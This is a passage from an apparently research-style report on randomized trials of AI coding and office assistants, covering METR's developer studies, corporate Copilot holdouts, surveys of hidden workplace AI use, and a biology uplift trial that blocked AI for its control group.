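| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. An 18% time saving would let a developer finish about 22% more tasks in the same hours. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither result rules out a small slowdown. The intervals also overlap so much that they give no good reason to think returning developers gained more than new ones.

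People have misread these numbers in opposite ways. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, although it moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects to posts that present the 18% as a proven boost to productivity. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers the trial only very weak evidence of how much. It bases this view partly on conversations with participants, and the first trial showed how unreliable developers' impressions can be.

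### The developers who stayed away

METR found it harder to recruit and retain developers for the second trial. One developer whom METR invited back from the first trial replied, "I'm torn", explaining that they wanted to help but also really liked using AI.

METR wrote that an increased share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, but it gave no percentage and judged that the selection problems affected a minority of developers and tasks. It still ran the trial, with more than three times as many developers and tasks as before. Some news reports turned this into a general refusal, which METR did not report. TechCrunch's *Coders are refusing to work without AI* (2026) said METR had found that most developers would no longer work without AI, even on a limited number of tasks. The Next Web's *Developers won’t work without AI anymore* (2026) said METR could not repeat its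 study because developers refused to take part. The 30% to 50% figure in METR's post refers to developers who held back some of their tasks, not to developers who refused to participate.

Refusals by even a minority of developers can distort the result if those who refuse differ from those who join. METR argues that the missing developers have the highest expectations of AI, so the trial probably underestimates how much AI helps. That may not hold, because high expectations went along with slower work in the first trial. Someone who declines because they enjoy using AI, like the developer who was torn, may not save much time with it.

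Still, METR is probably right about the direction of the bias. The developers in the first trial could tell which of their tasks suited AI better, and people who have used agents every day for months have had more chances to learn where these tools save time. The size of the bias is harder to estimate, because METR has no task times from the developers who didn't take part.

### The tasks that never entered the lottery

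Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, and wrote, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another said "my head's going to explode" about doing too much work the old way, and compared it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

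Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, 70 of them take nine hours each and the other 30 take two hours each. All 100 tasks would take 1,000 hours without AI and 690 hours with it, so AI saves 31%. If developers never submit the 30 tasks on which AI helps most, the trial compares 700 hours without AI to 630 hours with it and measures a saving of only 10%.

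Calculating the complier effect cannot correct this problem. If developers follow the rules on every task they submit, the compliance gap is 100 percentage points, so the formula divides the measured saving by 1 and leaves it at 10%. The formula adjusts for people who depart from their assignment, but the 30 missing tasks were never assigned.

Making developers submit every task would not recover the 31% if they then broke the rules by using AI on the 30 tasks regardless of the coin flip. The AI-allowed tasks would average 6.9 hours and the disallowed ones 7.6 hours. Developers would use AI on all the allowed tasks and 30% of the disallowed ones, a compliance gap of 70 percentage points. Dividing the difference of 0.7 hours by 0.7 gives a complier effect of one hour, which would still cover only the 70 tasks on which developers were willing to follow the rules. That is 10% of the time those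 tasks take by hand.

But a trial can teach much more when developers openly break the rules than when they quietly hold tasks back beforehand. In this case, METR could see that 30% of tasks lay outside the estimate and that each took two hours with AI. If the developers' forecasts of 10 hours by hand were roughly right, it could calculate that the total saving was close to 31%. That figure would mix experimental results with forecasts, but METR would at least know the size of the missing part.

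When developers hold tasks back, the possible range for the total time saved would be wide even if METR knew how many tasks were missing. In the example, AI might save none of the time on the 30 missing tasks or nearly all of it, so the total saving could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. From its survey, METR knows only what share of developers held something back, so a developer who kept out one task in 50 counts the same as one who kept out half.

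TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's public data to roughly gauge the possible size of the effect. Across all developers, AI cut task time by 6%. It cut time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and by 5% on other tasks. This fits the idea that AI helps more on the missing tasks. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%.

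TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the upper end of what the trial did observe, which gave an overall saving of about 20%. TFD presents this number only as a rough illustration. It could be too high if less than half is missing, and METR's impression is that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. It could also be too low, because a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 by hand involves a saving of 90%, far more than TFD assumed for the missing tasks. TFD also chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because it produced a larger difference.

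METR describes its estimate as likely to be a lower bound on the true effect. This is only loosely true. Selection probably pushes the estimate down, but chance could have pushed it up, and the intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. The trial also had other problems, not all of which make AI look worse.

### Unfinished tasks and unreliable clocks

In the first trial, developers left about as many tasks unfinished when AI was allowed as when it was not. In the second, some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. If they gave up on the tasks that would have taken longest without AI, the trial underestimated the time AI saves. If their reasons were unrelated to a task's length, the unfinished tasks would make the estimate less precise without biasing it.

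The developer who finished no disallowed tasks appears only on the AI-allowed side of the comparison, so their own speed doesn't cancel out. AI would look better than it is if that developer were unusually fast, and worse if they were unusually slow. One person out of 57 can't shift the result far, but the problem grows if others do the same.

Coding agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. Developers often worked on something else while an agent was running, and some told METR they found it difficult to divide their time between tasks. Whether AI appears to save time can then depend on how a developer records it. For example, a task that takes 40 minutes by hand might take 10 minutes of instructing an agent and checking its result, plus 50 minutes of the agent working alone. If the developer records the full hour, AI appears to increase the time by 50%. If they record only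 their own 10 minutes, it appears to cut the time by 75%.

Recording only the developer's own 10 minutes comes closer to what an AI lab wants to know, since the researcher can use the other 50 for something else. But this still overstates AI's benefit if switching between tasks slows down the other work. METR thought these timing problems were less serious than the selection of developers and tasks. That seems plausible for late 2025, but the timing problems would affect more of the data if more people ran several agents at once.

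Even an accurate measure of time can miss part of AI's effect. Some developers told METR that the quality of their work depended on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The time saved understates AI's benefit if AI led them to write more useful tests, and overstates it if AI led to worse code that someone had to fix later. Other developers said that agents had changed which kinds of task they attempted, which a comparison of times on the same task cannot capture.

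### How far the pay cut confuses the story

Based on interviews and surveys, METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers' higher expectations of AI. It acknowledges that cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also contributed. The second trial cannot separate the two causes because everyone in it faced both the newer tools and the lower rate.

Hourly pay partly compensates people for losing AI, since a task that takes longer by hand also earns more. In the developer's example of a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without, the 18 extra hours would earn $2,700 at the old rate and $900 at the new one. Someone who values their time at $100 an hour would therefore gain $900 from a ban on AI at the old rate and lose $900 at the new one. That person could sensibly submit the task in early 2025 and withhold it later, even if AI had not improved.

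Some evidence suggests that pay was not the whole explanation. The participant who did not expect to return because of the ban on AI said so after a trial that paid $150 an hour. Bloom also held back tasks during that trial, but his payment went to his employer, so his case shows little about the effect of pay. The rate was also not especially generous for such experienced people, and McKenzie describes it as not necessarily a competitive market rate.

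METR could test whether higher pay would make developers more willing to work without AI by randomly offering the next recruits either $50 or $150 an hour, then comparing how many decline and how many hold back tasks. Until someone does this, the second trial is good evidence that a control group without AI had become hard to recruit at $50 an hour, but weaker evidence that the same developers would have refused at $150.

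The lower rate did let METR collect more data. The first trial covered roughly 490 hours of task work, which cost about $74,000 at $150 an hour. If tasks in the second trial also averaged two hours, 800 of them would have cost $80,000 at the lower rate and $240,000 at the higher one. METR got more than three times as many tasks for a similar sum. The extra tasks made the estimate more precise but did not reduce its selection bias.

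### What could repair the design

METR's proposals include shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. Developers may tolerate a few days without AI more easily than several months, and METR could watch them more closely. But a short trial also makes it easier for developers to postpone a task until the following week, when they can give it to an agent. To prevent this, METR would have to randomize everything a developer does during those days, and even then it would learn little about projects that take months.

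It could also give everyone the same fixed task, which would prevent developers from holding back the tasks they most want to do with AI. People could still refuse to join, or drop out after learning that they had to work without AI. The larger drawback is that a fixed task is less realistic. In the first trial, AI slowed developers down more on tasks they already knew well, so an unfamiliar task set by an experimenter would probably make AI look more useful than it is in their normal work. Becker and colleagues deliberately used real tasks to avoid relying on results like those of an earlier experiment, in which developers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI. METR's own fixed-task pilot did not ask anyone to work without AI.

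A third proposal is to assign each developer to use AI for all their tasks or for none. Individual tasks would no longer be randomized, so developers would have no reason to hold particular ones back. But if developers chose their tasks after learning their assignment, those without AI could pick work that is easy to do by hand, and the groups' tasks would no longer be comparable. To prevent this, developers would have to commit to a list of tasks beforehand. METR also expects more people to refuse to participate under this design.

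It would also be much less precise. With 57 developers, each group would have about 28 people. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, such a trial could reliably detect only a difference of at least three-quarters of the standard deviation between developers. Experienced programmers differ a great deal in speed, so the trial could easily miss a moderate effect of AI.

One option METR did not list is to forbid AI on fewer tasks. If the lottery disallowed AI for 10% of tasks instead of 50%, a developer who submitted the task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI would risk an average of 1.8 extra hours instead of nine. Because an uneven split is less efficient, matching the precision of an 800-task trial would take about 2,200 tasks, but only about 220 of them would be done without AI, compared with 400 under an even split. This would not win over people who refuse to do any work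 by hand. It might persuade developers who object mainly to losing AI for half of their work to stay in the trial and submit their most AI-friendly tasks.

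## Company rollouts of coding and office assistants

Several large companies have kept an AI tool from some of their employees for weeks or months and compared them with colleagues who had it. Most of their employees had never used the tool being withheld, whereas METR struggled to find developers who would give up AI. The companies also had ordinary reasons to make people wait, such as a shortage of licences or a launch that would take weeks anyway. The tools date from 2022 to 2024 and were much weaker than today's coding agents, so the trials are now most useful as a record of how a holdout works in practice.

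### Who went without, and for how long

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed.

Microsoft began its trial in September 2022 with 1,746 developers. It randomly selected 50.4% of them for access, some individually and others by team, and emailed those selected an invitation to sign up. It told the control group nothing, which protected both the comparison and morale, because people who don't know they are in a control group have no reason to resent it.

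The secrecy became less useful as news of AI spread. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, developers in the control group started asking for Copilot. Some teams wanted it because they were building AI products. Microsoft gave the whole control group access in April 2023, about seven months into the experiment and earlier than planned.

Accenture's trial ran for the planned five months, from July to December 2023, with 320 developers in Southeast Asia. A lottery gave 61.3% of them access to the AI tool. Microsoft, which supplied the usage data, has no record of the control group's use before October. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial there in April 2023, for reasons unrelated to AI, when it laid off 42% of the participants.

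The manufacturer never had a lasting control group. It invited 3,054 developers over about six weeks in autumn 2023 and used a lottery to decide which teams went first. Cui and colleagues say the length of each trial depended partly on whether its coordinator could persuade managers to postpone the launch.

Many more companies used a lottery to assign licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could buy only 300 licences. It agreed to distribute at least 50 of them by lottery among at least twice as many workers, and to withhold licences from those who lost for six months. Five firms left early, and two others signed up but never carried out the lottery.

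Each firm could give its remaining licences, up to 250, to anyone it liked. Most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the trial because participants had only a 50% chance of a licence (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*). Excluding these workers probably made the lottery easier for managers to accept, but it also left the results without the people firms most wanted to have the tool, much as METR's second trial left out the tasks developers most wanted to do with AI.

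For *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial of three AI features in which 96 Google engineers worked on one complex task. The features significantly shortened the time engineers spent on it. The control group had to work without AI only for that task, which is a smaller sacrifice than going without it in their daily work. However, Paradis and colleagues warn that an effect from a lab study may not apply more broadly.

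### How many people used the tool

Only 8.5% of Microsoft's treatment group signed up for Copilot in the first two weeks. The company sent two reminders in February 2023, and take-up reached 42.5% within two weeks. The fast rise suggests that many developers had overlooked or forgotten the first email. The reminders may not explain the whole increase, because interest in AI was already growing and Microsoft had no comparison group without reminders.

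Accenture did more to promote Copilot, offering the treatment group online training and asking managers to encourage their teams. The group's take-up passed 60% within two months. The control group got access in December, but by April 2024 only 24.4% had adopted Copilot, compared with 69.4% of the treatment group. The training and encouragement may well explain the treatment group's faster start.

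Weekly use of Microsoft 365 Copilot peaked early, falling from 55% of workers with a licence in the first weeks to about 37% in the last two months. About 90% tried it at least once. The 37% figure is not directly comparable with Accenture's, because Cui and colleagues count anyone who has ever used the tool as an adopter.

Few people in the control groups obtained the withheld tool. Ten of Microsoft's control developers adopted Copilot before April 2023, and one of Accenture's did so before December. Some control workers in the Microsoft 365 trial also obtained licences. The employers controlled access to these products, so withholding them was much easier than enforcing a ban on all AI. Workers in the Microsoft 365 control group could still use ChatGPT, so that trial measured what Copilot added to whatever AI people already used.

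Cui and colleagues kept the early adopters at Microsoft and Accenture in the control groups, which preserves the random assignment. At the manufacturer, they dropped 24 developers who had started before their official date. This is a small version of the per-protocol mistake, because teams invited in the first week had little chance to start early, so the rule mostly removes eager developers from the later groups. Dropping 24 of 3,054 developers can hardly have affected the results.

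| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the lottery | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 | 7,137 |
| Longest wait | about 7 months | 5 months | about 6 weeks | 6 months |
| Take-up in the treatment group | 44.2% after 29 weeks | 61.7% after 21 weeks | 60–70% eventually | 37% a week by the end |
| Outcome | pull requests | pull requests | pull requests | weekly hours on email |
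| Intent-to-treat effect (standard error) | +3.9% (3.8) | +9.4% (9.7) | – | −1.3 (0.2) |
| Complier effect (standard error) | +22.2% (22.0) | +18.7% (19.0) | +54.0% (42.6) | −3.6 (0.4) |

### From take-up to the complier effect at Microsoft

Over the first 29 weeks of the Microsoft trial, the treatment group completed 3.9% more pull requests (batches of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to review) than the control group. Control developers had averaged 0.86 a week before the trial, so the difference is about one extra pull request per person every 30 weeks.

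The next step is to divide by the compliance gap. Since 44.2% of the treatment group had adopted Copilot by the end, it is tempting to divide by 0.442, which gives an effect of 8.8%. That would be wrong. Most adopters joined after the February reminders, and a developer who signed up in week 25 gained nothing from Copilot in the 24 weeks before. The gap has to cover the same weeks as the output. The published estimates imply that it averaged about 17.6 percentage points over the 29 weeks:

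complier effect = 3.9% ÷ 0.176 ≈ 22%

An adopter therefore completed about one extra pull request every five weeks. But the standard error is also 22 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 21% to a rise of 65%. Developers' output varied a great deal from week to week, and in many weeks they completed no pull requests, so even a trial with more than 1,500 people gives only an imprecise estimate when so few of them use the tool.

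To gain precision, Cui and colleagues gave more weight to weeks when the gap in adoption between the groups was wide, such as in March 2023. They also used data from after the trial, when the control group had access but was still catching up. These changes raise the estimate for Microsoft to 27.4% and cut its standard error to 12.9 points. Averaging the three companies, with more weight on the more precise results, gives their headline figure of 26.1%, with a standard error of 10.3 points.

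The weighting is sensible, because a week in which almost nobody uses Copilot provides little information about its effect. But the conclusion depends heavily on the weighting, since the unweighted average for the three companies is 18.7% with a standard error of 15.1, which is compatible with no effect. The companies ran the trials for their own business decisions and did not preregister an analysis plan, so readers have to trust that the choice of weights did not depend on the results. Adding the abandoned Accenture trial lowers the weighted figure to 21.3%. Adopters probably gain, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

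An effect on adopters is also easy to mistake for an effect on everyone offered the tool. Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, writes that Microsoft developers assigned to Copilot completed 12.9–21.8% more pull requests. That range is several times the 3.9% that Cui and colleagues estimate for assignment alone, and probably refers to the effect on adopters.

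### Email time and the choice of cutoff

The Microsoft 365 estimates are much more precise, partly because the trial had more people and time spent on email varies less than the number of pull requests. Workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email before the trial. Receiving a licence reduced this by 1.3 hours, and the estimated reduction for compliers was 3.6 hours.

A complier is someone who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they were given a licence. The licence raised the share of these regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.29 hours divided by 3.56 hours). But the 3.56-hour estimate comes from attributing the entire reduction to them, although many other workers used Copilot occasionally. If half of the treatment group were occasional users who each saved half an hour a week, they would account for 0.25 of the 1.29 hours, and the effect on regular users would be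 about 2.9 hours instead of 3.6. If any use at all counted as compliance, the complier effect would be only about 1.4 hours, because roughly nine in ten people with a licence tried the tool.

The result also depends on what counts as email time. Dillon and colleagues counted pauses of less than 15 minutes between emails as part of a session. Their earlier report, which covered 56 of the firms, counted only time spent reading emails and found a reduction of 12 minutes a week, or 31 minutes for people who used Copilot. People who handle email in fewer, longer batches can reduce their session time without spending much less time on each email.

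Workers who save time do not necessarily produce more. Dillon and colleagues could not see what workers produced, and they found no significant change in the time workers spent in meetings or the number of documents they completed. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which sells the product, although they had full discretion over the results.

### Why people left the tool unused

Around 30–40% of developers in the GitHub Copilot trials never tried the tool, even though it was free and worked within software they already used. Cui and colleagues have only anecdotes about why. The response to Microsoft's reminders suggests that inattention was one reason, and a lack of suitable work was probably another. DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, describes a three-week Copilot trial at Microsoft in which developers reported using the tool in 56% of daily surveys,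 and notes that developers do a lot besides writing code.

How much workers use an assistant seems to depend more on their employer than on their type of work. Workers with a licence at one firm in the Microsoft 365 trial used Copilot in an average of 6.3% of weeks, compared with 75% at another. Workers' employers accounted for 25.6% of the variation in use, their previous habits with email, meetings and documents for 11.8%, and their industry for under 5%. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management explain much of the difference between firms, but they had no data on either.

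People also stop using tools whose output they have to check. Lobentanzer describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which 238 physicians in 14 specialties either worked as usual or received one of two AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Physicians given a scribe used it in only 30–34% of visits, and about 15% never used it. They did not strongly agree that the scribe's notes were as good as their own, and the scribes occasionally made clinically significant mistakes. One scribe reduced time spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other had no significant effect.

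Low use of this kind may continue after the first weeks, even once people are familiar with the tool. Reminders can help people who missed an email, but they won't do much for a physician who has tried a scribe and found that correcting its notes takes too long. Counting users can also hide how little they use a tool. In another study that Lobentanzer reviews, the share of physicians using a scribe rose from 15% to 50% in eight weeks, while the share of notes written with it rose only from 5% to 15%.

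### Whether compliers resemble the keenest users

The complier effect in Microsoft's GitHub Copilot trial excludes very few always-users. Apart from the ten who got access early, control developers had to wait, however enthusiastic they were. Enthusiasts in the lottery therefore counted as compliers, as did people who signed up only after two reminders.

By the end of the data, 81.6% of developers with below-median time at Microsoft had adopted Copilot, compared with 72.1% of the others. The newer developers also seemed to gain more. Their pull requests rose by an estimated 39%, compared with 13% for the others, although a difference that large could easily be due to chance. If these estimates were exactly right and each group made up half the developers, the average gain would be 26.8% among adopters and 26% if everyone adopted. Differences in length of service therefore barely affect how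 well the adopters represent developers as a whole.

Adopters could still differ in ways that nobody recorded. Cui and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing the complier effect with a before-and-after estimate that covers everyone who adopted Copilot, including people who signed up without much encouragement. The before-and-after estimate was much lower than the complier effect at Microsoft (7.6% against 27.4%) but much higher at Accenture (52.7% against 17.9%). One explanation is that Microsoft's developers chose Copilot because they expected it to help, while some of Accenture's signed up to please their managers. But the complier effects are so imprecise that chance could explain both differences. Before-and-after estimates are also biased if people adopt a tool just as their workload changes.

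### How a phased rollout works

A phased rollout uses a delay that would happen anyway. Suppose a company wants to give a coding tool to 60 teams but can train only 10 teams a week, so it sets the order by lottery. In the first week it can compare 10 teams that have the tool with 50 that are still waiting. The split is 30 and 30 in the third week, and 50 and 10 in the fifth. In the sixth week the last teams get access and the comparison ends.

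The lottery adds no waiting, because the teams wait a combined 150 weeks in any order. Keeping 30 teams without the tool for six months would add up to 780 team-weeks of waiting. The company gives up only the chance to start with the teams that would benefit most. A lottery may also seem fairer than letting managers choose, since every team has the same chance of an early place and knows that its turn will come. When licences are scarce, a lottery similarly leaves no more people without the tool than any other way of handing them out. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies and list phased rollouts among the solutions they proposed.

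The weakness is that people need time to start using a tool. If teams in the example took two weeks to adopt it, those invited in the fourth and fifth weeks would start too late to contribute anything, and nobody would be using it during the first two weeks. This delay can make estimates much less precise. The manufacturer's trial, for example, had nearly ten times as many developers as Accenture's, but its standard error was more than twice as large, partly because it assigned whole teams instead of individuals.

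A short rollout also measures only the first weeks of use, when some people are still learning and others are trying the tool out of curiosity. Teams that expect access soon may postpone work that suits the tool, which would make it look better than it is. Comparing teams that have just got the tool with teams that got it earlier can understate its effect. If the early teams are still improving by 3% as they learn, and a late team improves by 10% when it gets access, the comparison gives an effect of only 7%. It is more accurate to compare teams that have the tool with teams still waiting. The Microsoft 365 trial avoided this problem because each firm had control workers who were waiting throughout.

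### Encouragement without withholding

An encouragement design lets everyone use the tool and randomly chooses who gets a reminder, a training session or a manager's recommendation. Suppose a company trains half of its employees, and 60% of the trained employees then use the tool, compared with 40% of the others. If the trained half completes 2% more work, that gain must come from the 20% whom the training persuaded to use the tool, so using it raised their output by 10%.

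No employee loses anything, so there is little to resent or evade. But the exclusion restriction can fail. For example, a session that also taught people to write better tests would make the tool look more useful than it is. The estimate covers only people whom a training session can persuade to use the tool.

Microsoft's trial turned into something similar after April 2023. Both groups could now use Copilot, but the treatment group had received the invitation and reminders, as well as a head start. By January 2024, 75.6% of the treatment group had adopted the tool, compared with 64.0% of the control group. That gap of 11.6 points is too small to measure much. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a trial with such a gap needs about 74 times as many people as one with full compliance. The same problem would arise at any company where nearly everyone already uses AI, because reminders could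 add few new users.

### The limits of these trials

No company could continue its comparison after the last group got access. The longest wait was seven months, and for most of that time few of Microsoft's invited developers used the tool. Cui and colleagues tested whether the gains grew after three months of use, but the experimental estimates were too imprecise to tell.

The Microsoft 365 trial also measured the effect of giving AI to scattered individuals. The median participant had one close colleague with a licence. Dillon and colleagues suggest this is why workers changed how they handled email, which they could do alone, but not how much time they spent in meetings, which requires a group to agree. They found no significant difference between participants with more and fewer licensed colleagues, but even in the half with more, only 37% of close colleagues had a licence. A team that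 reorganised its work around AI might gain much more, or it might find that someone has to review all the extra output.

Most importantly, the control groups kept working as they always had. Nobody had to relearn how to write code by hand, cancel a project planned around an agent, or give up a familiar tool. The short wait for an optional autocomplete tool in 2022 is therefore weak evidence that researchers would tolerate losing a coding agent in 2026.

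Randomized holdouts of newer coding tools at large companies are hard to find. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman et al., 2026), for instance, examined how developers' output varied with how much they used Copilot, but usage wasn't randomized. After a company has launched its first AI assistant, it can still stage the launch of each later tool, but the people waiting will be using the previous one, so the comparison measures the improvement between the two tools, not the effect of having AI at all.

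## Quiet use of AI by control groups, and trials that policed it

Microsoft could keep GitHub Copilot from its control group in 2022 because it controlled the licences. A lab can't enforce a no-AI control, which forbids all AI assistance, in the same way because anyone with a phone can open a free chatbot. The lab must either trust its researchers or police them. Surveys of ordinary workplaces roughly indicate how many people use AI without permission or without saying so, and a 2025 biology trial shows how much work it takes to keep a control group almost free of AI.

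### What workers admit to

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports on a survey of employees in 47 countries (more than 32,000 of them, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page). In the survey, 58% said they intentionally used AI tools at least every few months. 57% said they had hidden their use of AI at work or presented its output as their own, 56% had used AI without knowing whether they were allowed to, and almost half had broken their employer's policies. These totals include people who did these things only rarely.

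These percentages almost certainly refer to employees who use AI, not to all employees. In the same set of questions, 72% said they had put less effort into their work because they could rely on AI, but only 73% of all employees ever used it. If the percentages cover only AI users, about 42% of all employees hid their use.

Using AI without mentioning it is different from breaking a ban on it. An employee who has a chatbot tidy up a memo and doesn't mention it may be within the rules. A researcher in a control group could also break a ban openly, which does less harm to a trial than breaking it secretly because the lab can count the violations.

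Breaches were most common among employees who said their employer had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. The University of Melbourne and KPMG take this as a sign that outright bans may be ineffective. But any use of generative AI is a breach where it is banned, while people without a policy have none to break. If only AI users answered these questions, the comparison also leaves out everyone who obeyed the ban.

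Danish data are better for judging bans because they include people who don't use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including software development, at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. About 43% said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, 21% said it allowed this, and 6% said it banned it. Among similar workers, 47% had used a chatbot for work without encouragement and 83% with it. Under a ban, use was roughly a third of the baseline rate. If the baseline is the 47% figure, about one worker in six had used a chatbot despite the ban.

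So bans seem to stop most people but not everyone. The Danish figure is only a rough guide, because some of these workers may have used a chatbot before the ban, and employers did not impose bans at random. Bans persist mainly in jobs that involve sensitive data or require high accuracy, where workers may have had less use for a chatbot.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revised version of the study, looked separately at employers that did not encourage chatbot use, provide a company chatbot or offer training. About 41% of their workers had used a chatbot at work, but only 7% did so daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. Many employers that don't promote chatbots still allow them, so the 41% were not necessarily hiding their use. In a trial, a control group in which four in ten people ask a chatbot one question is still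 close to a no-AI control, but a few people who rely on one every day could change the result.

### What self-reports miss

People may not admit to breaking rules even in an anonymous survey, and the University of Melbourne and KPMG warn that their figures may be too low for this reason. People may also use AI without noticing. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) relies on a 2024 European survey of whether people at work "use artificial intelligence that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations". As the paper points out, the answers cover only tools that workers are aware of, not AI built into background systems. The University of Melbourne and KPMG survey deliberately left out such passive use, for example in email filters and search engines.

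Asking only about intentional AI use is reasonable in a survey of habits, but in a trial it would miss some use by the control group. A control researcher who reads an AI summary at the top of a page of search results could truthfully say that they had not intentionally used AI.

All these survey answers date from around 2024, and few respondents were AI researchers. Someone who works with a coding agent all day has much more to gain from breaking a ban than an office clerk had then. But people in a trial have agreed to its rules and know the reason for them. In METR's first trial, for instance, reviewers found AI use in only about 6% of the recordings in which it was forbidden. The surveys therefore can't predict how many researchers in a lab's control group would cheat, but they are a good reason to measure it.

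### A biology trial with AI blocked

The research nonprofit Active Site went much further than METR to keep AI out of its control group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes its trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that people could misuse. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

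Participants went online only with laptops and phones that the study supplied. For the control group, Hong and colleagues blocked every AI tool they knew of, both on the devices and on the network, including AI summaries in search results. They also blocked email and messaging apps, which could have been used to ask for help. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and nobody was allowed to study the tasks at home.

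Monitoring software recorded which programs and websites participants used and for how long. The researchers also kept search histories and, for the AI group, the conversations with the models. None of this covered participants' own devices outside the sessions, so Hong and colleagues relied on a survey for those. When people finished or left the study, they had to say whether they had ever used an AI tool during it. In the control group, 65 said never, two said once and two said occasionally (in up to a quarter of sessions). The other seven did not answer.

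That makes four admitted violators out of 69 people who answered, or about 6%. If the seven who didn't answer had all used AI too, the share would be 11 out of 76, or 14%. The true figure could be even higher if some people lied. Participants received a bonus for completing the protocol, so anyone who thought admitting AI use might cost them the bonus had a reason to hide it.

Most of the AI group used their tools heavily, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. Two people withdrew within 48 hours without using them at all, and a few others barely used them. The share of participants who used AI at all was about 92 percentage points higher in the AI group than in the control group, or 83 points higher if the seven missing control participants had all used it. Very few trials of AI tools come this close to full compliance.

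AI made no clear difference to the main outcome. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). Contamination is a poor explanation, since few people admitted to it and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The difficulty of the tasks was a more serious problem. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only nine people succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When they pooled all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

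Over the eight weeks, control participants also became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while participants who had AI became less convinced that it helped. The temptation to break a ban may therefore depend as much on what people expect a tool to do as on what it can actually do.

One of METR's researchers helped run the trial, which METR says cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. It took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and AI companies released four frontier models during the trial. A lab would avoid some of this expense because it already employs the participants, but it would have to pay for monitoring and would lose research output.

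A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, was closer to a workplace experiment. Employees with no experience of this kind of laboratory work tried to make bacteria produce a particular peptide, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. The researchers also recorded how participants interacted. Direct observation can catch one participant telling another what an AI suggested, which would not appear in a device log.

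### Why a lab is harder to seal off

In interviews with 16 practitioners, Paskov and colleagues heard about both contamination, where control participants use AI themselves, and spillover, where its benefits reach them through coworkers. One interviewee expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where people in the control group usually cannot get the drug. Interviewees also said that longer trials in realistic settings are more prone to both problems, while short, tightly controlled ones may provide little information about normal work.

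The practitioners suggested several remedies, and the biology trial used some of them. Some would suit an AI lab better than others. Only one of the 16 practitioners worked at an AI company, and biology was the most common subject of the studies they discussed.

Restricted laptops and blocked websites would stop a lot of casual AI use, but AI researchers need access to models for their research. Someone who trains a model has to ask it questions to find out what it has learned. The lab would therefore have to let control researchers test a model but forbid them to ask it to fix a bug, and a firewall can't enforce a rule that depends on why someone is using the model.

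The lab would also have to find every place where AI is built into its ordinary tools. Code editors complete lines automatically, internal search may summarise documents, and an AI reviewer may comment on each proposed change to the code. Switching off AI review for control researchers would leave more checking to their colleagues, some of whom may be in the treatment group. If the lab left it on for everyone, which is also defensible, the control group would still be using AI, and the trial would measure what the other AI tools add to AI review.

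Physical separation worked in the biology trial because each participant worked alone and started from scratch. Practitioners suggested separating groups by scheduling them at different times or recruiting people from different places. Neither would help much in a lab where researchers build on the same code. A control researcher in another city would still benefit when a colleague used an agent to speed up the shared model-training code.

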